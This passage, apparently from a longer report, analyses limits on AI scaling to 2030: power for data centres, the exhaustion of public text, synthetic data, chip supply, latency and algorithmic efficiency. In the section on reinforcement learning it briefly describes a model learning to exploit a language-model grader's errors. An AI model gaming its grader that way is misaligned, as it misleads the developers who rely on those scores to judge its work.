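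Larger projects have since kept up a similar pace. New Carlisle grew from 398 MW in June 2025 to 910 MW nine months later, and Colossus 2 grew from 239 MW in October 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026. In August 2025 EPRI listed OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as planned to reach 1.2 GW by 2026. By November 2026 Abilene had 824 MW of IT power, or about 1.0 to 1.15 GW with cooling, which was close to its target.

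This list of record-holders leaves out the projects still waiting for equipment. The IEA used satellites to track on-site gas projects and found that many remain at an early stage. Power demand from AI data centres also changes suddenly and by large amounts, and gas plants struggle to follow it without batteries. The best-funded companies can evidently get a gigawatt within about two years, but hundreds of developers can't all do so while competing for the same turbines.

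Companies can build solar plants in under two years without waiting for turbines. But training needs steady power day and night, and current battery systems run down after a few hours. Nuclear power would be steadier but will come later. Data-centre operators have signed conditional agreements for 45 GW from small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but those reactors have not been built yet.

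The grid has room for more data centres if they can switch off when other customers need the most power. Utilities build enough capacity for the few busiest hours of the year, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25% during those hours. For a site that normally runs at full power, that is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year.

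A training run lasting several months could probably survive such interruptions, but Ostrovsky cautions that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

### Training across several sites

Developers can also get round the limits of a single site by splitting a training run among several. During training, the chips process a batch of text, share corrections to the model's parameters, and start on the next batch. Each site can process part of the batch alone, so the sites need to communicate only when they share corrections. EPRI reports that developers have already synchronised data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

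Distance slows the exchange between data centres, but not enough to prevent a training run of the size that the trend gives for 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 report describes a hypothetical 11,000 km loop of optical fibre connecting data centres around the United States. A signal would take 55 milliseconds to go round, and each exchange would need two trips, so about 240 million exchanges could take place in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, a model could train on about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is 300 times the size that the trend gives for 2030.

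Bandwidth, the amount of data the fibre carries each second, is a tighter limit. The corrections for a model with 16 trillion parameters come to about 256 trillion bits per exchange. A single fast switch from 2024 would take five seconds to send them, which would limit the largest run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well below the trend. But developers can install many switches side by side, and switches are improving. Epoch AI estimated that the links possible by 2030 would allow runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, above the trend.

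In October 2025 Epoch AI described how a developer could run a 10 GW training job across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need about 830 MW on average, which the largest sites now have. Epoch AI still expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts first, because a single site is simpler to run.

Spreading a run across sites relieves local grids, but the country still has to generate the power. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 120 GW used by all of American industry in 2025. If they had 15 GW at the end of 2025, they would have to grow 46% a year to reach 100 GW five years later. The country would have to supply about 7 GW of new capacity in 2026 and 32 GW in 2030. From 2000 to 2010, when American utilities were building gas plants quickly, they added an average of 25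 GW a year for all their customers. If AI's demand kept growing 46% a year after 2030, it would rise by another 46 GW in 2031 and 67 GW in 2032.

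## When will language models have used all public human text?

The stock of human writing grows only a few per cent a year, while the datasets that train leading language models have been growing 2.7x a year. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that models would be using all the useful public text sometime between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central date. In an earlier version of the paper, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) had expected high-quality text to run out around 2024. Once models have used all the text, developers could keep training on it but couldn't get larger datasets from it.

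### Measuring the stock

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the web from Google's search results. If a word appears on one page in every thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million pages that contain it, then Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. They did this calculation for 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They estimated that these pages contain 510 trillion tokens of text, or about 2,000 tokens a page.

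Most of this text is too poor to train on. According to Epoch AI, the makers of the public dataset FineWeb discarded about 85% of their tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 40% of the web was good enough, and that training on it several times could be equivalent to having up to five times as much text. For example, keeping a fifth of the web leaves about 100 trillion tokens, which are equivalent to 300 trillion if training on them three times is as useful as training on new text. They estimate this effective stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

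The web may be larger than estimated. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, are in English, but one survey puts the English share of web content at about 20%. If the survey is right, the web could be 2.25 times the estimated size.

Google's index has not grown steadily over the past decade, even though more people go online every year. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that dead pages may cancel out new ones, since 2% to 16% of links break each year, or that Google may limit the size of its index. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI expects the text on the web to grow 50% by 2030, or about 7% a year. Other researchers use 3%. Either rate is so far below 2.7x that it barely affects the date.

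### Two forecasts of demand

Villalobos and colleagues combined two forecasts of dataset size. The first extends the historical growth rate, which they measured at 2.4x a year. The second estimates how much text a developer would need to make the best use of their training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C operations needs √(C / 0.3) tokens, so datasets double each year if compute grows 4x a year.

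"Will we run out of data?" calculated that 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which it expected in 2028. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which compute growing 4x a year would reach about five months earlier. Compute has stayed close to that schedule. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, growth of 4x to 5x a year leads to 5 × 10²⁸ between May and November 2028.

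In a simpler calculation, Epoch AI's 2024 report compared the whole indexed web, about 500 trillion tokens, with the largest known dataset, about 15 trillion. About 30 times as much text is enough for a training run 900 times as large. At 4x a year, compute grows 900-fold in about five years, so developers would reach this "data wall" in 2029, with a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. On trend, a run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A compute-optimal run of that size would need about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the central estimate of the effective stock.

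### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2022 paper divided text into two stocks. A summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), gave a date for when each would run out.

| | October 2022, high-quality text | October 2022, low-quality text | June 2024, all usable public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of the stock | 9 trillion words (11 trillion tokens) | 740 trillion words (930 trillion tokens) | 300 trillion effective tokens |
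| Past growth in datasets | 1.7x a year | 1.7x a year | 2.4x a year |
| Date of full use | Before 2026 | 2030 to 2050 | 2026 to 2032 |

To estimate the stock of high-quality text, Villalobos and colleagues looked at the datasets developers were using in 2022. About half of the data was web text that had passed some filter, such as readers' votes, and much of the rest was books, scientific papers and code. They estimated how many words of books, papers and code existed, assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of any high-quality dataset, and scaled up to get the total. The scarcity of books and papers therefore limited the whole estimate.

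Two findings from 2023 raised estimates of how much text is available for training. Carefully filtered web text trained models at least as well as hand-picked collections, which increased the estimated stock of high-quality text fivefold. Other experiments showed that models could be trained on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five.

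The effective stock in the 2024 paper is about 27 times the high-quality stock in the 2022 paper. Datasets growing 2.4x a year take 3.8 years to grow that much, which accounts for the projected exhaustion date moving from 2024 to 2028. At the older growth rate of 1.7x a year, the extra stock would have lasted more than six years, so faster growth in demand cancelled part of the gain.

The 2022 forecast was right about demand but underestimated the stock of usable text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in spring 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. This exceeded the forecast's estimate of 9 trillion words of high-quality text, in the year predicted. Developers did not run out, because they had learned to use text that the estimate had left out. The world's copper reserves grew after 1970 for a similar reason.

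### A worked example

Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens make a convenient starting point for a crossing time. The effective stock of 300 trillion is 20 times as large, so at 2.7x growth the largest dataset reaches it after

ln 20 / ln 2.7 = 3.0 years

which is spring 2027. If the stock grows 7% a year, the date is less than three months later. The table gives the dates for other stocks and growth rates.

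| Effective stock | Datasets grow 2x a year | 2.4x a year | 2.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | Early 2027 | Mid-2026 | Spring 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | Summer 2028 | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | Spring 2030 | Early 2029 | Mid-2028 |

At 2.7x growth per year, the tenfold uncertainty about the stock moves the date of full use by only 2.3 years. Any method that doubles the effective stock postpones that date by about eight months.

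Developers can also use up the stock sooner by overtraining, which means training a model on more text than is compute-optimal. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that developers rarely follow the Chinchilla rule for models they plan to deploy, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run.

If a developer uses m times as many tokens per parameter with the same compute, the dataset grows by a factor of √m and the model shrinks by the same factor. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, which is about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio. A compute-optimal run with the same compute would have used 4.6 trillion tokens, so Llama 3 used 3.3 times as much text, or about √11.

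Overtraining by a factor of five needs 2.2 times as much text. In the compute-based forecast, where datasets double every year, this moves the full use of public text from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 needs ten times as much text and moves the date to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues found that overtraining this much could maximise profits if demand for AI was sensitive enough to price and quality. But in September 2025 Epoch AI still placed the full use of public text in the future, so developers had apparently not overtrained their largest models that much.

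### The forecast since 2024

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of growth in training datasets, 2.7x a year, is slightly higher than the 2.4x in the forecast. At the higher rate, language models would have used all public human text five months earlier. Epoch AI kept its range for the stock of text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and thought that training runs could use all of it before 2030.

The amount of text the largest models now use is less certain. Extending the trend from Llama 3 gives about 52 trillion tokens by July 2025. If xAI had spent all of Grok 4's training compute on text at the Chinchilla ratio, it would have used about 41 trillion. The trend reaches 180 trillion by October 2026, more than half the effective stock. The true figure could be much lower, because Epoch AI expected growth in human-written training data to slow as developers moved compute to reasoning training.

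Publishers' restrictions reduce the stock of text that developers can use. Publishers can block the programs that copy web pages, and courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted text counts as fair use. Epoch AI's 2024 report argued that restrictions were unlikely to remove much text, because individual bloggers would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work and large publishers could sell licences, as Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *Time* and Vox Media had already done with OpenAI.

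The arithmetic supports this view, at least for the date. If restrictions removed half the stock, full use would come eight months sooner. The 2022 paper estimated that digitised books and scientific papers totalled at most 2.8 trillion words, or 3.5 trillion tokens. Losing all of them would remove only 3.5% of a stock of 100 trillion distinct tokens and bring the date forward by about two weeks.

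Copyright restrictions could reduce the quality of training data as well as the amount. Epoch AI expected them to most affect books, papers and reputable news, which are among the most accurate text developers have. A dataset of the same size without these sources could produce a worse model.

### Repeating the same text

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for several passes over the same text, called epochs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that repeating text for up to four epochs was nearly as good as using new text, but that further epochs helped less and less. It also found that adding computer code could double the useful data. Code would not double the largest datasets, because the 2022 paper estimated that there were at most 4.2 trillion words of public code.

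Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss, a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. With ordinary settings, too many epochs raised the loss because the models overfitted, meaning they learned details of their training text that don't help predict other text. Making the model larger eventually raised the loss too, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula can't account for overfitting, because in it the loss always falls with more epochs. When fitting the formula, they had left out most of the runs that overfitted.

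Kim and colleagues prevented the overfitting by strengthening weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual value. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew, following

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 1.4 billion parameters has a predicted loss of 3.47, so even an infinitely large one would gain only 0.04.

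They did better with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged. As they added more 300-million-parameter models, the loss approached 3.27. They estimated that large ensembles of large models could match the best possible result of the ordinary method with 5.17 times less text. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement.

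At 2.7x growth a year, a 5.17-fold gain would postpone full use by about 20 months. But the experiments were far smaller in scale than the web, since 100 trillion tokens is 500,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used. They expect the gain to persist at larger scales, but they are extrapolating from small models.

Later work has refined the method at similarly small scales. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that earlier recipes could make the loss rise as compute increased. They got steady improvement from 100 million tokens by adjusting the settings to the size of the run and using ensembles. *q0* (2026) proposes combining snapshots from one long training run, instead of training each ensemble member separately, to reduce the compute needed.

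Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on ordinary text and on copies with randomly hidden words. When added to strong weight decay, this had the same effect as using about 1.3 times as much text, which is equivalent to three months of growth at 2.7x a year. They also tested a claim that diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden words, make much better use of scarce text than ordinary language models. With weak weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the reported advantage had come from comparing diffusion with a poorly tuned ordinary model.

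*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) shows that the useful number of epochs depends on how developers train. Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on a billion tokens, stopped improving after 8 epochs when each parameter update used a batch of 512 text sequences, but after 20 epochs with batches of 64. Small batches make the updates noisier, which seems to prevent overfitting. Further changes, such as cutting the documents into new sequences for every epoch, raised the number to 32.

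Training with small batches takes a long time, because each update has to wait for the one before, and adding chips helps only up to a point. Min calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion distinct tokens could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best result. A developer with only months to train would have to use larger batches and accept a higher loss.

A developer can also keep the text fixed and use the extra computing to train a larger model, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. They calculated that this could improve a model as much as a 100-fold increase in compute-optimal training, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more computing. Progress could then continue at a slowing pace for three to six years. This is probably too optimistic, because their calculation assumes that a shortage of text hurts large and small models equally,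 whereas Xu and colleagues found that it hurts large models more.

### Synthetic text and model collapse

Language models can write text for other models to learn from. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year, although most text written for users would make poor training data. Synthetic text works best when a program can check it. In coding, for example, a developer can have a model write many solutions and keep only those that pass a set of tests.

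Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated what it would cost to replace human text altogether. Suppose a developer wants to train a new model with N parameters on D tokens, using ten times as much compute as its present model. Under the Chinchilla rule, the present model has N/√10 parameters. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Reasoning step by step makes this ten times as expensive, but the report assumes that it also makes the text as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating the dataset then takes

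10 × 2 × (N/√10) × D ≈ 6.3 × N × D

operations, about the same as the 6 × N × D needed for training. Synthetic text would therefore double the total, which at 4x growth sets a developer back by six months. Epoch AI called this very speculative, because nobody had yet shown it working for the main training of a leading model.

The main danger of training on generated text is model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues described it in a 2023 paper subtitled "Training on generated data makes models forget". Suppose a fact appears in one human document in a million, and a model reproduces it exactly that often. If the developer generates a million documents for the next model, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. Once the fact is missing from a dataset, no later model in the chain can learn it, so rare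 knowledge disappears first.

This example assumes that each model learns only from the one before. If the developer keeps the original human text in every dataset, the fact remains available. Checking the output also helps by removing errors before the next model learns them, but it can't restore what the model never wrote.

Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that training on a model's output isn't always harmful. They trained a 300-million-parameter model to imitate another of the same size and design, and the copy had a lower loss than the original. They tried this for only one generation, so the result doesn't rule out collapse over many.

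By September 2025, Epoch AI reported a widespread belief that the newest leading models relied heavily on synthetic data. This suggests that developers find synthetic data useful, but not that it can replace human text. A model can generate only what it has learned or can work out, unless something outside it, such as a test or an experiment, adds information.

### Images, video and private messages

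The internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. To compare them with text, Epoch AI's 2024 report counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. After adding these to the text and adjusting for quality, repetition and growth, the report estimated that developers would have 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens by 2030. That is enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, and most of this range is above the trend in training compute for 2030.

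The result depends heavily on how many tokens each image or second of video is counted as. One model from 2024 encoded each image as 1,024 tokens, and at that rate the same pictures and video would come to about 20 quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that speech yields no more than 5 tokens a second, so if speech is the useful part of a video, all the video together would add at most 50 trillion tokens.

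Neither count measures how much a model learns about language or reasoning from pictures. Models trained on both speech and text have sometimes done better than models trained on only one, but Epoch AI found too little research to say whether video could replace text at scale. Developers will train on images and video anyway, because customers want models that can interpret them.

Private text is also plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold a similar amount. These figures are rough. They got 3 quadrillion tokens for all platforms when they scaled up from Facebook's share of web traffic, but 140 trillion when they scaled up from Reddit's.

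Even if developers could use all private text, they would run out only about a year and a half later. Using it would seriously violate the privacy of people who never expected an AI model to learn from their messages. The text is probably lower in quality than ordinary web pages, and no single developer could train on all of it because rival companies hold different parts.

### Learning from problems with checkable answers

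In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The developer needs a set of problems and a way to check the answers, but no human-written solutions. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. That is at least tens of thousands of generated tokens for each human one.

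With reinforcement learning, a developer can use ten times as much compute by having the model make more attempts at harder problems, without finding the √10 (about 3.2) times as much human text that the forecasts assume it would need. Epoch AI therefore thinks training compute could keep growing to 2030 even if human text runs out.

R1 had already learned language and general knowledge from ordinary training before it began solving problems, so it doesn't show that a model can do without human text. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. Epoch AI points to early evidence that reinforcement learning may be less effective than learning from a stronger model.

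The method also needs a dependable way to check the model's work. A program can test code or verify a proof, but it can't reliably judge a legal argument or a history essay. Developers can ask another language model to grade such work, but the model in training will then learn to produce work that the grader scores highly, even where the grader is wrong.

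## Which limit comes first, and what would it do to AI progress?

In 2024 Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit on the largest training runs, with chips close behind. In 2026 chips are the scarcer of the two, although power could still be the tighter limit by 2030. Either shortage would slow the growth of computing power but not stop it. How much this would slow AI progress depends mainly on whether researchers can keep improving algorithms without more computing power, and they disagree about that.

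### The 2024 ranking

Epoch AI's 2024 report gave a range for the largest training run each limit would allow in 2030. The last column divides that range by 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size the trend gives for that year.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 0.05–1.5 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1–10 |
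| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5–25 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3–1,000 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 15–500 |

The tightest limit sets the maximum size of a training run. A run on trend would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and would need about 6 GW of power. Epoch AI's central estimate was that the best-supplied developer could get 8 GW, 1.3 times what the run needs. Its central estimate for chips allowed 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 4.5 times what the run needs. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the run would probably be feasible, and that power was likely to be the first constraint and chips the second.

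A trend that fits within the central estimate for every limit can still fail, because any one limit is enough to stop it. If four independent limits each had an 80% chance of allowing a training run, the chance that all four would allow it would be 41%. Epoch AI's limits are partly correlated, so the joint odds are better than this.

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit, but thought that spending could expand it more easily than chip production. Many companies can build power stations, and there was precedent for adding 100 GW, while new chip factories need enormous capital and highly specialised workers.

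### The latency limit

Latency is the delay before a result arrives, however small the job. It matters because parts of training can't overlap. Text passes through a model's layers in order, and each update to the parameters has to wait for the one before. A training run therefore lasts at least

minimum time = number of updates × number of layers × delay per layer

An Nvidia A100 chip takes about 4.5 microseconds to do even a tiny matrix multiplication, and eight linked chips take another 9.2 to combine their results, for a total of 13.7. Each layer needs four multiplications in a row, and training goes through the layers once forwards and once backwards, so the delay per layer is 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds.

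Suppose the delay is 120 microseconds per layer, each update uses a batch of 60 million tokens, and the developer will train for up to nine months. Epoch AI calculates that the largest possible model has 700 trillion parameters, which implies roughly 850 layers. At 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, or 230 million updates of a tenth of a second each. The whole run takes 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the trend for 2030. But a cluster that large has to pass results between servers, which is slower. If this raises the delay to 400 microseconds per layer, the limit falls to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

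Larger batches would reduce the number of updates needed, but only up to a point. Each batch gives an estimate of how the parameters should change, and once that estimate is good, more text barely improves it. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses a formula in which an update achieves 1/(1 + B/b) of the best possible improvement, where b is the batch size and B is the "critical" batch size, at which an update achieves half. Doubling the batch from there doubles the computing per update but raises the improvement only to two-thirds.

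They find that the latency limit rises with the square of the run's length, because a developer with twice the time can train a model twice as large on twice as much text. Cutting the delay to a tenth would also raise the limit a hundredfold, and they doubt that hardware like today's could do better than that. They put the limit for a three-month run at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is 6,000 times the size of Grok 4's training run. If training runs grow 4x to 5x a year, developers would not reach that low end before the end of 2030.

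Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also describe a problem that arrives sooner. As a developer spreads a training run over more chips, each chip does less arithmetic for every number it sends or receives, until it spends much of its time waiting for data. For H100s in servers of eight, this happens when a three-month run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the trend continues, runs will reach that size between late 2027 and spring 2028. Beyond it, ten times as many chips do only about five times as much computing, which makes any shortage of chips or power worse.

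Longer runs or tighter links between chips could get around this limit. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, a nine-month run could be nine times as large before hitting the same problem, which is close to the 2030 trend. Linking all the chips as tightly as those inside one server would raise the threshold about twentyfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did not model Nvidia's newer racks, but these should help because they link 72 chips instead of eight.

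### Chips or power?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* keeps the 2024 report's conclusion that scaling could continue to 2030 but changes some of the reasoning. It projects that the largest run of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP and draw about 10 GW. That is half the compute of the 2024 projection but more power, mainly because the runs are shorter. The 2024 report assumed runs of about seven months, but by 2025 leading developers' runs had reportedly settled at around two. With the 2024 report's assumptions about chips, 10²⁹ FLOP in 60 days does need about 10 GW.

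*AI in 2030* also treats investment as the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI judged that the technical obstacles could be overcome if investors kept paying, but it could not predict whether they would.

The evidence since then doesn't support ranking power as the first limit today. American AI data centres added power faster than the 2024 report had projected, while chip makers ran short of memory and packaging. In November 2026 Epoch AI still described demand for chips as greater than supply. But this shortage affects everything AI companies do with chips, whereas the 2024 ranking was about a single training run. A leading run uses only a few per cent of the world's computing, so a developer determined to stay on trend could take chips from other work.

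Power may still be the first limit in 2030, but only narrowly. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, about an eighth of American AI capacity. American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030. If the largest developer keeps an eighth of that and uses 80% of its share for one run, the run would have 10 GW, which is what *AI in 2030* says it requires. If world chip sales double every year, a developer with OpenAI's 11% of the world's computing could give the run about 37 million H100-equivalents. By the 2024 report's conversion, that is enough for 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, three times the requirement. Either estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, and utilities may not meet the forecast demand of 100 GW.

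A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that text will run short much sooner than usually forecast. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. The post suggests that a model using one parameter in 32 might train best on 240 tokens per parameter instead of 20. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, more than the whole unfiltered Common Crawl archive contains.

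If this is right, the same supply of text allows runs only a twelfth as large as those in the table, and the low end drops to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, below the low end for power. But the ratio of 240 is an extrapolation, and by the post's own account, repeating text would ease the shortage somewhat. Reinforcement learning would ease it too, since it needs little human text. Data still has the widest range of the limits, but the post's argument is a good reason not to assume it comes last.

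### How one limit affects another

Developers can often relieve one shortage by making another worse. Training time is the clearest example, because a longer run needs fewer chips and less power but risks producing an outdated model. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have grown 1.4x longer each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. If that trend continues, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

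This is hard to reconcile with the two-month training runs in *AI in 2030*. If those are typical, runs may already have stopped getting longer. When they do, growth in training compute will slow from 5x a year to 3.6x, unless developers add chips 1.4 times as fast as before.

Developers can also use computing to make up for missing data, but the amount needed varies widely. Epoch AI estimated that using synthetic text would double the computing needed for a training run, which would set developers back six months if computing grows 4x a year. When DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero, it used about 100 times as much computing on simulated games as on training the model itself. If language models needed that ratio, the delay would be 3.3 years.

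A developer that can't enlarge its training run can let the finished model do more work on each question. Epoch AI finds that ten times as much computing for inference can replace roughly ten times as much for training, and vice versa. Suppose a company uses 10 units of computing for training and 10 for inference. If it were limited to 1 unit for training, it could get the same results with 100 for inference, a total of 101 instead of 20. A limit on single runs therefore need not limit what the models can do, but working around it takes more chips overall, and developers are short of chips now.

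Money relieves shortages only after a delay. The 2024 report allowed three to five years for new power to become available after a decision to expand the supply, which means that much of the power developers can use in 2030 depends on decisions they make by 2027. Epoch AI expects such delays to lengthen as projects grow, which would also slow funding from investors who commit money in stages.

### Getting more from the same computing

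Algorithmic efficiency is the reduction in computing needed to reach a given capability. If methods improve threefold in a year, a model that took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train last year takes 3 × 10²⁶ now. A developer that also has four times as much computing can train as if it had 12 times as much. Researchers call this combined measure effective compute.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 measurements of how well language models predicted text between 2012 and 2023. It found that the computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8x gain per year. The 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x per year.

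Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked at the increase in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. They estimated how much of that increase more training compute could explain and attributed the rest to algorithms. This gives algorithmic progress of 3.5x a year, with a range of about 2x to 37x.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct check, which looks for models that match an earlier model's capabilities with less compute. The savings range from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of around 10x. The paper calls this method quite unreliable. Few such pairs of models exist, and a short gap between releases can produce an absurd annual rate. For example, a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart would compound to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, over a year.

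The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues looked only at the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill and colleagues used task length, which also reflects what developers do afterwards, such as reinforcement learning, so gains there raise only their estimate.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the same improvements save far more computing in large models than in small ones. It compares an estimated 22,000-fold gain over ten years (2.7x a year) with a gain of about 20-fold (1.35x a year) for models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP. At the scale of 2023, 72% of the gain, measured in logarithms, came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer that language models use today. Most of the rest came from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data.

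The 3x yearly gain in efficiency is therefore an average over a few large jumps, and nobody can plan when the next one will come. If part of the gain appears only when developers train larger models, that part will also shrink when computing grows more slowly, which would make efficiency a poor substitute for more chips.

### Does efficiency reduce demand?

Better algorithms would relieve a shortage of chips if customers kept asking for the same amount of work, but Jevons's argument about steam engines suggests they would ask for more. Suppose new methods cut the computing needed for a task to a third, and the price falls with it. Total computing then stays the same if customers buy three times as many tasks, and rises by two-thirds if they buy five times as many.

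The tenfold yearly growth in demand for tokens may be partly a rebound of this kind. Epoch AI notes that efficiency gains lower the cost of a given quality of answer, which makes new uses worth paying for. *AI in 2030* similarly notes that AI's power consumption has soared while its methods have become orders of magnitude more efficient.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of price, because models have also become much better and customers would have wanted more of them even at the old prices. Data centres in the 2010s are a counterexample, since their computing grew several times over while efficiency gains kept their electricity use almost flat.

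The rebound is probably stronger in AI today because the leading developers want more computing than they can get. A developer that learns to train the same model with half the chips has good reason to use the other half to train a better one. Efficiency gains then improve what AI can do with the available chips but do little to delay the point when demand catches up with supply.

### Task length when computing slows

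The research organisation METR measures AI agents by their "time horizon". This is the length of software task that an agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to this trend if computing power grew more slowly.

Their model has two parts. In the first, the horizon depends on effective compute. They compared smaller and larger versions of two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that tenfold more compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. In terms of growth constants,

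growth in horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3.5x, effective compute grows 14x and the horizon grows 3.3x, so the horizon doubles every seven months.

In the second part, algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which need compute. The growth constant of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to that of experimental compute. Slower compute growth therefore slows the horizon's growth both directly and through algorithms, and if the growth constant of compute halves, so does that of the horizon.

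The assumption about algorithms matters more than the rest of the model. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow a hundredfold if growth in computing falls from 4x to 2x a year, which halves its growth constant.

| Yearly gain from algorithms before the slowdown | Computing keeps growing 4x | Computing slows, algorithms don't | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 3.7 years |
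| 10x | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |

If algorithms improve 10x a year regardless of what happens to computing, halving the growth constant of computing delays a given advance in AI by about four months. If algorithms depend on computing, the advance takes twice as long.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under that projection, an AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Later milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would slip by one year, and one due at the start of 2033 would slip by five.

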